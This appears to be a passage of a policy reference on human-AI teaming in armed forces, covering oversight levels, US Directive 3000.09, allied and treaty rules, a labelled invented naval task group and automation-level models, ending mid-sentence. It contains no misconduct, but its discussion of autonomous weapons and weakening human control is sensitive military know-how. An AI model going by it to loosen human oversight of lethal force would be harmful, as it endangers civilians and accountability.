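# Policy requirements for human-AI teaming in military forces: oversight levels, required interaction and interoperability standards

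## What human-AI teaming means in a military force, and who makes the rules

In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems share a task and depend on each other to complete it. In armed forces, the AI systems rank targets, steer vessels, sort surveillance images and, in some defensive modes, fire weapons. People set the aims, settle doubtful cases and are accountable for the result. A policy for such teams sets written requirements for how far a person must take part before the AI system acts, what information the two must exchange, who is fit to supervise, what tests the team must pass, and which technical standards let the equipment of different services and allies work together. Several authorities write those requirements, from the states that conclude treaties down to the captain who signs a ship's standing orders, and policy staff need to know which of them can decide what.

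### Teammate or tool

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a scientific committee of the US National Academies, sets two conditions for an AI system to count as a teammate rather than a tool. The people and the system must depend on each other to reach a common goal, and the system must have some autonomy in carrying out its part. A rifle, helmet or map does not qualify as a teammate, however heavily a soldier relies on it. Similarly, several people who each report separately to a superior and wait for individual orders are not a team.

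Autonomy in this sense is specific to a function. The committee asks from whom a person or system is autonomous, and to do what. A person who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action, while a spacecraft that enters safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for protecting itself. The same system can therefore be a tool for one job and a teammate for another. A radar console that only plots contacts is a tool. If it also chooses which contacts to track more closely, and relies on the operator to identify the ones it cannot, the operator and console are a team for that job.

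The committee reports an objection to the word "teammate" from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks it raises expectations that designers cannot meet and may mislead users. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which present the machine as serving people's goals under people's control. The committee agreed that the AI systems of the time fell well short of good teammates, but it kept the word for three reasons. Armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, so a team member need not be human. Calling a person and an AI system a team does not make them equal in responsibility or authority. Finally, the more a system can do by itself, the more coordination it needs.

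Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes the animal comparison further. He describes people who work with an autonomous or opaque system as its "handlers", much as a soldier handles a dog, and argues that responsibility for what the system does stays traceable to them even when nobody can fully predict it. He acknowledges that the comparison is flawed and treats it as a starting point. He wants people eventually to regard such systems as collaborators, which puts him closer to the committee than to Shneiderman.

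Wood's discussion of trust also helps show how the word "teammate" could mislead. Drawing on the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he separates trust in performance (is it capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). A targeting system might find enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians beside them. Calling a system a teammate plausibly encourages both kinds of trust, though a good test record supports only trust in its performance.

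The dispute matters less for drafting policy than it seems, because none of these writers holds the machine responsible. The danger is loose wording such as "the team identifies the target", which doesn't specify which member did so or who is responsible for it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, is more precise because it places the duty to act with care and within the law of war on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon.

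### Four levels of human oversight

An oversight level is how much a person must be involved before an AI system acts. The four labels in the table are provisional and unofficial.

| Level | How it works | If the person does nothing | Common phrase | Nearest US weapon category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI system recommends and a person carries out the action | No action follows | None settled | Semi-autonomous if the aid is part of a weapon system, otherwise none |
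| Approval | The AI system prepares an action and carries it out only after a person approves | No action follows | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto | The AI system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it | The action goes ahead | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Advance limits | A person sets targets, area and duration beforehand, and may be unable to intervene afterwards | The action goes ahead | Human out of the loop | Autonomous, or semi-autonomous if a person chose the particular targets |

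The biggest difference between oversight levels is between requiring an operator's approval to fire and only letting the operator veto the shot. An operator who looks away for twenty seconds delays the shot if the system needs approval, but lets it happen if the system needs only the absence of a veto.

An oversight level applies to one function in one mode, and a ship will normally run several levels at once. The level describes the procedure, not the quality of the person's decision. A NATO working group that the National Academies cite listed five requirements for meaningful human control: freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An operator who approves every recommendation within a second because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough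 checking) satisfies a level that requires human approval but meets few of those requirements.

### Where the US categories fit badly

The Department of Defense classifies weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that allow a person to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

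The "loop" phrases come from academic and public debate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. But the US never required a "human in the loop". The phrase did not appear in defence policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published before the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023. The revised directive's glossary has no entry for it either. The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not set a single level.

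The two schemes can classify the same homing missile very differently. Suppose an officer picks out one hostile ship and fires a "fire and forget" missile, which then steers itself and cannot be recalled. Under the scheme based on who can still intervene, the missile in flight is under advance limits. In US terms it is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. The Department of Defense also counts missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. If a crew fires the same, unmodified missile into a crowded strait without those precautions, that classification becomes hard to defend.

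The opposite mismatch arises with a defensive gun that picks its own targets while an officer stands by to stop it. The gun counts as autonomous, even though a person can intervene for longer than with the missile.

One approval can also cover attacks on several ships, because a specific target group may be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, though not a type of vessel. Just Security describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear from the directive whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or how far the commander's original choice still covers what the drones hit. Boats can scatter too, so a naval policy needs a rule for this, such as ending approval when the group breaks up or after a set time.

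Some weapons can do more than their users let them do. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone runs the whole mission. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator in practice makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone is part of what makes it autonomous. The official wording supports this only in part. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon *is intended* to engage only targets an operator selected. A drone with an unused autonomous capability seems to meet both definitions. A policy should therefore record both the modes a system has and the mode in which the force intends to use it.

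Software that only advises poses a different problem. If it is part of a weapon system and cues or prioritises targets for an operator, the weapon is semi-autonomous. A separate decision-support system on a staff officer's screen has no obvious place in the scheme. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that people wrongly read the US definition as being about drones and munitions, when its test of selecting and engaging targets applies equally well to the software that commands them. The argument is strong for software that can order a strike without a person. However, the paper also includes any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would cover a good deal of purely advisory software that its own proposed definition leaves out.

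The terms are even looser outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons notes that international forums use no agreed definition of them. Two allies can both promise a "human in the loop" and mean different things by it. It is safer for them to specify, for each function, what happens if the person does nothing.

### Who writes the rules

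Six layers of rule bear on a human-AI team. From the top down they are:

1. The law of armed conflict, which states make by treaty and by custom. Allies may differ in which treaties they have ratified.
2. The national directive, which a defence ministry writes within the limits that the legislature and the head of government set.
3. Doctrine, which joint staffs and the services write to describe how forces normally fight with a given kind of equipment.
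4. Rules of engagement, which political leaders and senior commanders issue for an operation. They are orders on when, where and how the force may use its weapons.
5. Technical standards, which standards bodies and ministries' engineering offices write. They cover matters such as message formats, interfaces and methods of safety analysis.
6. Unit procedure, which a ship's captain or a squadron commander writes: who sits at which console, who may change the mode, what words they use.

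A lower layer of rules may generally tighten what a higher one allows, but not loosen it. Rules of engagement can forbid automatic fire that the directive permits, and a captain can insist on a second officer at the console. Technical standards fit awkwardly into this hierarchy because they rank low in authority but can determine whether an order can be carried out. For example, an allied officer can't exercise a veto over a vessel if no message format can transmit it.

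Documents issued at the same level can also differ greatly in binding force. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, Alissa Czyz, the director of the review, pointed to the weakness of setting out the tenets in a memo rather than a department instruction. A memo's contents can become binding if another document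 requires them. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles also began as a memo, in 2020, and Directive 3000.09 now requires AI in weapons to follow them.

The higher-level rules also change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by early December 2026. Congress may also add rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a panel has approved some, though its vote does not make them law. Because the directive is due for yearly review, those who write doctrine or unit procedure under it should plan to recheck their work as often.

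Suppliers have also tried to set limits through their contracts, which the US government opposes. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions. The June memorandum then required national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which forces depend or block its use.

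### An invented task group

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A task group escorts merchant ships through a narrow strait. Nation A provides a frigate whose air-defence aid tracks incoming aircraft and missiles, ranks them by threat and can fire automatically. Nation B provides four armed uncrewed surface vessels, which people supervise over a radio link that may fail. Nation C provides unarmed reconnaissance drones.

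Suppose one of Nation C's drones spots a low-flying attack drone beyond the frigate's radar horizon. The frigate's aid ranks it as the most urgent threat, and one of Nation B's vessels has the best shot. The engagement now involves equipment from three nations, so three national directives may apply. Nation C's drones are unarmed, so a directive with the scope of the American one would not cover them, even though the shot depends on their report. The officer on the frigate may be used to vetoing shots, while Nation B's supervisor expects to approve them. If neither acts, the crews could disagree about whether the vessel should fire.

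Equipment and authority are only part of what such a group has to settle. In 2021 CNA, a US research organisation, reviewed six strategy documents of the Department of the Navy and found that they dealt with the technology of human-machine teaming and largely neglected the people. One memorandum told the Navy's warfare requirements staff to provide a new force of crewed and uncrewed units and gave the personnel staff no matching order to provide the sailors. A complete policy for the invented group would have to answer these questions, in this order:

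1. Which rules already bind each nation's ships, vessels and drones, and which of them can the policy staff change?
2. How much human oversight does each function need, and in which circumstances may the level change?
3. What must people and AI systems tell and ask each other, and how quickly?
4. Who may supervise, after what training, and how many systems at a time?
5. What must the people and the AI systems show together in tests before they deploy, and who monitors them afterwards?
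6. Which common technical standards do the services need for their systems to exchange data and commands?
7. How do allies with different laws and national caveats agree on one way of working?
8. Which of these requirements rest on good evidence, and which on judgement that later experience may overturn?

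## Finding the rules that already apply

Before drafting new policy, staff need a register of the rules that already bind each unit. The most useful register has one row for each function (ranking threats, firing, steering, passing on a sighting) rather than one for each ship, because a rule that governs a ship's gun may not apply to its steering. Each row records which rule applies, which edition the staff read, who can change it, and what it leaves uncovered, which is where new policy is needed.

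The United States is a good worked example because its main directive is public and detailed. Suppose for now that all three nations in the invented task group have adopted the American rules word for word.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense issued the current version of Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. It binds the military services, the joint staff, the combatant commands and the department's agencies, and it covers the design, purchase, testing and field use of weapons. It also applies to weapons that use nonlethal or non-kinetic force, so it would cover a system that selected speedboats by itself and stalled their engines with a microwave beam.

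The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This is the most concrete limit in the directive, and a drafter can put numbers to it. Suppose Nation B's supervisor lets a vessel engage inside a two-mile circle for ten minutes (invented figures). When the vessel reaches the edge of the circle or the ten minutes are up, it must stop or ask for further input.

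The glossary defines some of the remaining terms, but not "engage". "Target selection" is the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. An "operator" is a person who operates a platform or weapon system. This definition causes a small problem for a task group, because the weapon categories depend on what an *operator* selected, while the central rule also refers to commanders. If the commodore on the frigate chooses a target and Nation B's supervisor only enters it at a console, it is unclear which of them selected it. Unit procedure should name one.

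The directive defines "failure" broadly to include human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, jamming and decoys, so an operator's misreading of a display counts as a failure, much as a software fault does. Designers must reduce the chance of failure to an acceptable level, but under the definition this does not mean never engaging targets.

None of this bans autonomous weapons. Just Security says the directive can naturally be read to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says it is aware of no report to the contrary. That reading goes further than the text, which requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. No such approval for an offensive system has come to light. Just Security also notes that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed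 jet skis, could eventually produce an offensive, fully autonomous weapon.

### What the directive misses in the task group

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, and any system that is not a weapon system. The table shows how those exclusions apply to the invented group.

| Function | Does the US directive apply? | Other rules for the register |
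|---|---|---|
| The frigate's air-defence aid fires automatically while an officer can stop it | Yes, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Law of armed conflict, rules of engagement, weapon safety rules |
| The same aid ranks threats and an officer selects the targets | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | The same |
| Separate staff software suggests where to send escorts | No | AI ethical principles, doctrine |
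| Nation B's armed vessels fire | Yes | Law of armed conflict, rules of engagement, weapon safety rules |
| Nation B's armed vessels steer | Barely: its weapon categories depend on targets, not navigation | Collision regulations, law of the sea |
| Nation C's unarmed drones search and report | No | AI ethical principles, aviation law |
| Any unit disrupts an enemy network | No | Law of armed conflict, cyber policy |

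The drones are the most awkward gap, because the directive doesn't directly cover them unless they are armed, yet an unarmed drone that mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft can set off events that end in a strike. The directive may still cover the drone's reports indirectly, because it requires a weapon's data sources to be transparent to the people who use the weapon and open to audit by them. It is doubtful that this clause covers a video feed from another country's aircraft, so a coalition policy should address such feeds explicitly rather than rely on it.

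The cyber exclusion also means, oddly, that the directive applies if the frigate stops a hostile boat with the microwave beam but not if it stops the boat by breaking into its control software. There may be good reasons for separate cyber rules, but an officer with both tools at one console will need to know that they carry different obligations.

The remaining American policy for AI that isn't a weapon is mainly the five AI ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" requires that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the principles sets an oversight level for any function. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, is also relevant to the drones. It exempts military aircraft from most of its rules, but member states must have regard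 for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their military flights.

### Navigation rules for uncrewed vessels

Nation B's vessels will spend nearly all their time navigating rather than shooting, so the steering row deserves more care than it usually gets in weapons policy. The 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGs) apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can use. Warships have no general exemption. A government may make special rules for warships and ships in convoy, but only about additional lights, shapes and whistle signals. A vessel of unusual construction may also carry its lights and sound signals differently. A naval vessel must still give way, keep a safe speed and respect traffic lanes.

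A very small craft may not count as a vessel. The definition covers anything used, or capable of being used, "as a means of transportation on water", and a car-length boat carrying only a camera arguably transports nothing. A prudent navy would still treat it as a vessel, because a tanker's crew who meet it at night cannot know how its owner has classified it.

The rule on look-outs is harder to satisfy. It was written with a sailor in mind, and requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing", as well as by all other suitable means. Cameras and microphones that relay to a supervisor may well be enough, but it is less clear that software alone would be, particularly once the radio link has failed. The regulations also hold the owner, master or crew answerable for neglecting the ordinary precautions of seamen, and a navigation program is none of these. Finally, they allow,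 or even require, a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and that judgement is difficult to specify in advance.

A vessel can signal that it is "not under command", so that others must keep clear, only if some exceptional circumstance prevents it from manoeuvring properly. A lost link is hardly exceptional in a strait where planners expect jamming, so a navy may not be able to rely on that status when a link fails. It would be safer to require that each vessel can keep avoiding collisions by itself, whether or not it still has authority to fire.

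The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous merchant ships. Under its 2025 timetable, the IMO would adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The code covers cargo ships under the main treaty on safety at sea, which excludes warships, so it will not bind Nation B's vessels. It may eventually bind some of the merchant ships they escort.

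The IMO's vocabulary doesn't transfer well either. Its 2021 review of existing rules used four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with some automation, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship. These degrees depend largely on where the people are and don't cover what happens if a supervisor does nothing. But the IMO's work does contain one idea worth borrowing, which is that every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it, however it is operating. A navy could name such a person for each uncrewed vessel on each watch.

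Lawyers may also disagree about whether an armed uncrewed vessel is legally a warship. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, bears the marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and has a crew under military discipline. Nation B can argue that uniformed remote supervisors are a crew, but others may answer that the drafters meant people on board. The dispute has little effect on immunity from foreign courts, which government ships on non-commercial service have anyway. It matters more for the right to attack, which the traditional law of naval warfare reserves for warships. Nation B's lawyers and its partners' lawyers should each put their view in writing before the vessels sail.

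The same convention requires ships passing through an international strait to follow the collision regulations. If a ship with sovereign immunity commits a violation that causes damage to a country bordering the strait, the ship's flag state is responsible. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts its navigation rules as customary law.

### Is "appropriate" enforceable?

The register now has an entry for every weapon in the group, but the main American entry contains a phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the directive does not define. Arms Control Today notes that the phrase has long lacked a clear definition, and critics consider the word "appropriate" empty. If nobody can say what level would be inappropriate, a reviewer has no ground on which to reject a weapon, and a commander can claim afterwards that whatever happened was appropriate.

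The United States replies that the vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. Other relevant considerations include the weapon's function, the time available to engage and the ways the system might fail.

An officer overseeing the frigate's gun may have time for little more than a veto when a sea-skimming missile approaches in open water. The same officer could reasonably be required to approve each shot at a slow drone passing near a passenger ferry. A single fixed level of oversight would either severely weaken the defence against the missile or be too lax near the ferry.

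The reply is a convincing argument against one universal level, but a much weaker defence of relying on the directive's general standard. If the right level depends on context, somebody has to decide what it is for each context and write it down, which the standard does not do. The standard does have some force, because senior officials must verify that people can exercise appropriate judgment with most new autonomous weapons before they enter service. The deputy secretary may waive that review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the standard itself. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships from sudden attacks by engaging materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, are exempt from the review, so the frigate's automatic mode would probably go through under ordinary procurement rules.

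A navy's policy staff also can't count on much help from the centre. KJZZ reports that the congressional audit of Pentagon AI projects found a staff shortage in the division that helps manage education on the department's AI guidelines. The division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The people who write doctrine and unit procedure are therefore best placed to define "appropriate" in practice.

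### What changed in 2026

The White House's memorandum, NSPM-11, dates from 5 June 2026, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a notice by the American privacy group EPIC that criticises the administration's commitment to civil liberties. The memorandum allowed 90 days for updating Directive 3000.09, and that period ended on 3 September, apparently without a public update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. Until a new text appears, the register should cite the January 2023 edition and mark it as under revision.

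According to the memorandum, the White House wants an update that accounts for fast-changing AI capabilities, respects the chain of command and speeds adoption, while keeping systems "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". The closest concept is controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Controllability would be a poor substitute for human judgment, because a supervisor with a veto would satisfy it, and arguably so would a commander who grounds a drone fleet after the first bad strike.

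The memorandum also rescinds the previous administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to take the human out of the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Any row in the register that cites it is out of date, even if other policies keep a similar rule. The new memorandum orders a classified annex as well, so Nations B and C may have a partner whose full rules they are not allowed to read.

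In April the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how US forces decide what to strike. It did not announce the revision, which became known in June through Bloomberg's reporting, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and predicts systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms of this reference, that is a move from advice or approval to veto. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

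The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. Both this statement and the chapter may be accurate, since the chapter concerns the future rather than the present. But the statement is broader than the department's own directive, which provides for defensive weapons that select and engage targets under supervision, though the department may not count those weapons as AI. Either way, policy staff shouldn't treat a press statement as a rule.

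The new chapter probably permits nothing yet, because it is only a forecast and because doctrine sits below the directive and cannot loosen it. Procurement staff can use it to decide what kind of system to ask for, which may matter more in the long run. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It does add material on reducing harm to civilians. The latest public edition is from 2018, so an ally that wants to check any of this has to ask for a copy of the new one.

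Congress could settle some of these points by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy. The framework would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute and, as Arms Control Today describes it, spell out part of what the phrase demands:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its action.
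- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- Controllers must receive adequate data for monitoring.
- The system must keep records of its target-selection data and logic.

It would also bar the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered. The committee was generally friendly to autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its list would still address much of the complaint about vagueness, because an inspector can check whether a system keeps records or allows manual control. But it would leave unclear when a veto is enough and when a person must approve.

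The framework is not yet law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from mid-November, reports that the House passed its own version 216–212 in July, that an attempt to open Senate debate failed the same month, and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The new Democratic majorities would then start again, with Jack Reed in line to chair the Senate committee. Reed co-wrote the bill on which the framework is largely based, so the text would have a fair chance of returning.

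A new US command may soon write doctrine too. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a 3 December memo with plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October. The Senate draft of the NDAA would make a similar command responsible for doctrine and interoperability. Support in Congress is uncertain, and a register that names the owner of each rule should allow for changes of owner.

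### Limits that a supplier sets

Contracts can restrict a system as effectively as directives can, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is relevant here. Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current AI models are too unreliable to run weapons without a person and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use the models for such weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and that the government and the chain of command, not a vendor, decide what is lawful. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

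A navy should take both sides' arguments seriously. A crew in combat can't have a supplier switch off or restrict the software that tracks incoming missiles, and commanders answer to elected leaders in a way that companies do not. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a warning about reliability isn't less true because it comes from a contractor. The White House memorandum firmly supports the government's position. It bars companies from disabling systems and directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Waivers can last no longer than a year.

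The dispute also shows why definitions matter. Anthropic's exclusion concerned "fully autonomous" weapons, but the directive defines autonomous weapons without separately defining "fully autonomous" ones. The frigate's automatic mode is autonomous under the directive, yet an officer can stop it, so it is unclear whether such a clause would forbid it. A staff that buys commercial AI should list each licence restriction beside the function it affects and get the supplier's interpretation in writing. If the supplier has given up all restrictions, the only remaining limits are the military's own rules.

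### The wording that allies use

In reality, Nations A, B and C would not all follow the American policy. The table compares it with the policies of three allies and NATO.

| Authority | Main document | Wording on the human role | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No category of weapon as such |
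| United Kingdom | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022); JSP 936 (2024) | "Context-appropriate human involvement", with clear human responsibility | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets without that involvement |
| Australia | *System of Control* paper for UN talks (2019) | A "system of control" built up in layers from design to use | No category of weapon as such |
| France | Ministerial policy (2019); defence ethics committee opinion (2021) | Human command must keep control of the use of force | Fully autonomous lethal weapons |
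| NATO | Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | No category of weapon; the principles cover military AI in general |

JSP 936 is a Joint Service Publication, a rulebook that applies across the British armed forces and defence ministry. It turns the principles of the 2022 policy into duties for AI projects, such as naming responsible officers and assessing ethical risks. Its scope is wider than the American directive's because it covers AI unrelated to weapons. It would apply to a British equivalent of Nation C's unarmed drones.

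Three of the five rows depend on the word "appropriate" or a compound of it, which makes the texts easy to agree on but of limited use for running a ship. The French policy's prohibition on "fully autonomous" weapons is narrow. The French ethics committee reserved that term for weapons that could change their own rules of engagement without any assessment by human command. The frigate's gun, which fires at incoming missiles under fixed settings, would count as only partially autonomous. Under the American policy it is an autonomous weapon, but both countries allow it.

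Australia's paper takes a fundamentally different approach, treating control as the combined effect of many measures, including legal review, testing, training and mission orders, and placing less weight on the moment of firing. This accurately describes how armed forces constrain weapons in practice, but it makes a failure in one measure easy to excuse by pointing to the others. None of the five texts specifies, for each function, what a system must do when its supervisor does not respond.

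### International talks

The law of armed conflict already applies to every weapon in the group. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. Countries that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not joined it, but its directive requires legal reviews as a matter of policy. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

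The latest attempt to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

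The consensus rule explains much of the outcome, because any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a proposal. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A policy staff can reasonably assume that this forum will produce no new treaty obligations before late 2028, but it would be rash to assume none after that. Contracts for vessels that will serve for twenty years should therefore allow for changes to their software and controls.

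Governments have made looser promises at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover all military AI, not only weapons. The United States endorsed the statements from the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not. The declaration is not binding, but a signatory's ministers may well cite it when they decide what their ships can do under another country's command. If Nation B has signed and Nation A has not, the commodore should find out before the group reaches the strait whether Nation B regards the declaration as a reason to withhold automatic fire.

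## Setting the level of human oversight for each function

Few rules in the register specify how much a person must take part in a given function, so the policy staff must choose the level of oversight. Because a ship uses several levels at once, the staff splits the mission into functions, judges each by the same criteria, and records the chosen level and the reason for it.

### Dividing the mission

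Most of the invented task group's work falls into six functions: navigating, detecting objects, classifying them, nominating some as targets, engaging those targets and assessing the damage. Nominating needs its own entry because a correctly classified object may still be a poor target. For example, an AI system may correctly identify an enemy patrol boat, but the boat would be a poor target if it were towing a damaged ferry.

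*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles remotely and described ten levels of automation. The table gives the scale in its usual condensed form and matches each level to the nearest of the four oversight levels.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest oversight level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task | None |
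| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options (2), a short list (3) or one suggestion (4) | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or when its own program calls for it (9) | Advance limits, if someone set any |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Advance limits, if someone set any |

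Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. The scale does not account for limits a person sets beforehand, so a gun confined to one arc of sky for ten minutes could be at the same level as a gun with no limits.

A single number also can't describe a machine that searches by itself but waits for permission to shoot. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. In the task group, detecting is acquisition, classifying is analysis, nominating is choice and engaging is execution. Damage assessment starts the cycle again, and navigation runs through all four stages continuously.

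The model's primary criteria for a proposed level are its effects on people's workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills. Its secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This order follows from the paper's premise that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply replace it. For example, an officer who no longer classifies radar contacts every day will be worse at it when the software fails.

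These models are better for specifying who may do what than for predicting how a crew will behave. In a reply to a paper by David Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The staff should therefore treat its table of levels as a proposal that trials at sea may overturn.

### Judging each function

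Five criteria are enough for a first pass:

- Consequence: what is the worst that a wrong action could do, and to whom?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the action, or stop it halfway?
- Time: how long does a person have to decide?
- Predictability: can the staff describe beforehand what the system will meet?
- Link: will the supervisor still be in contact when the decision comes?

Combining the answers into a single score can hide a failure serious enough to rule a system out. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses a similar method for cyber weapons. It rates human control from 0 to 1 on understanding, prediction, override, time and audit, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds the results. With five equal weights, a weapon that gives its supervisor no time still scores 0.8 if it does perfectly on everything else. The paper also found no published research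 on what the weights should be. Its test for prediction is useful for a naval staff too. A system scores 0 if its choice of targets is opaque to the people who authorise it, and 1 if they can list the possible targets in advance.

A sequence of decisions is safer than a sum:

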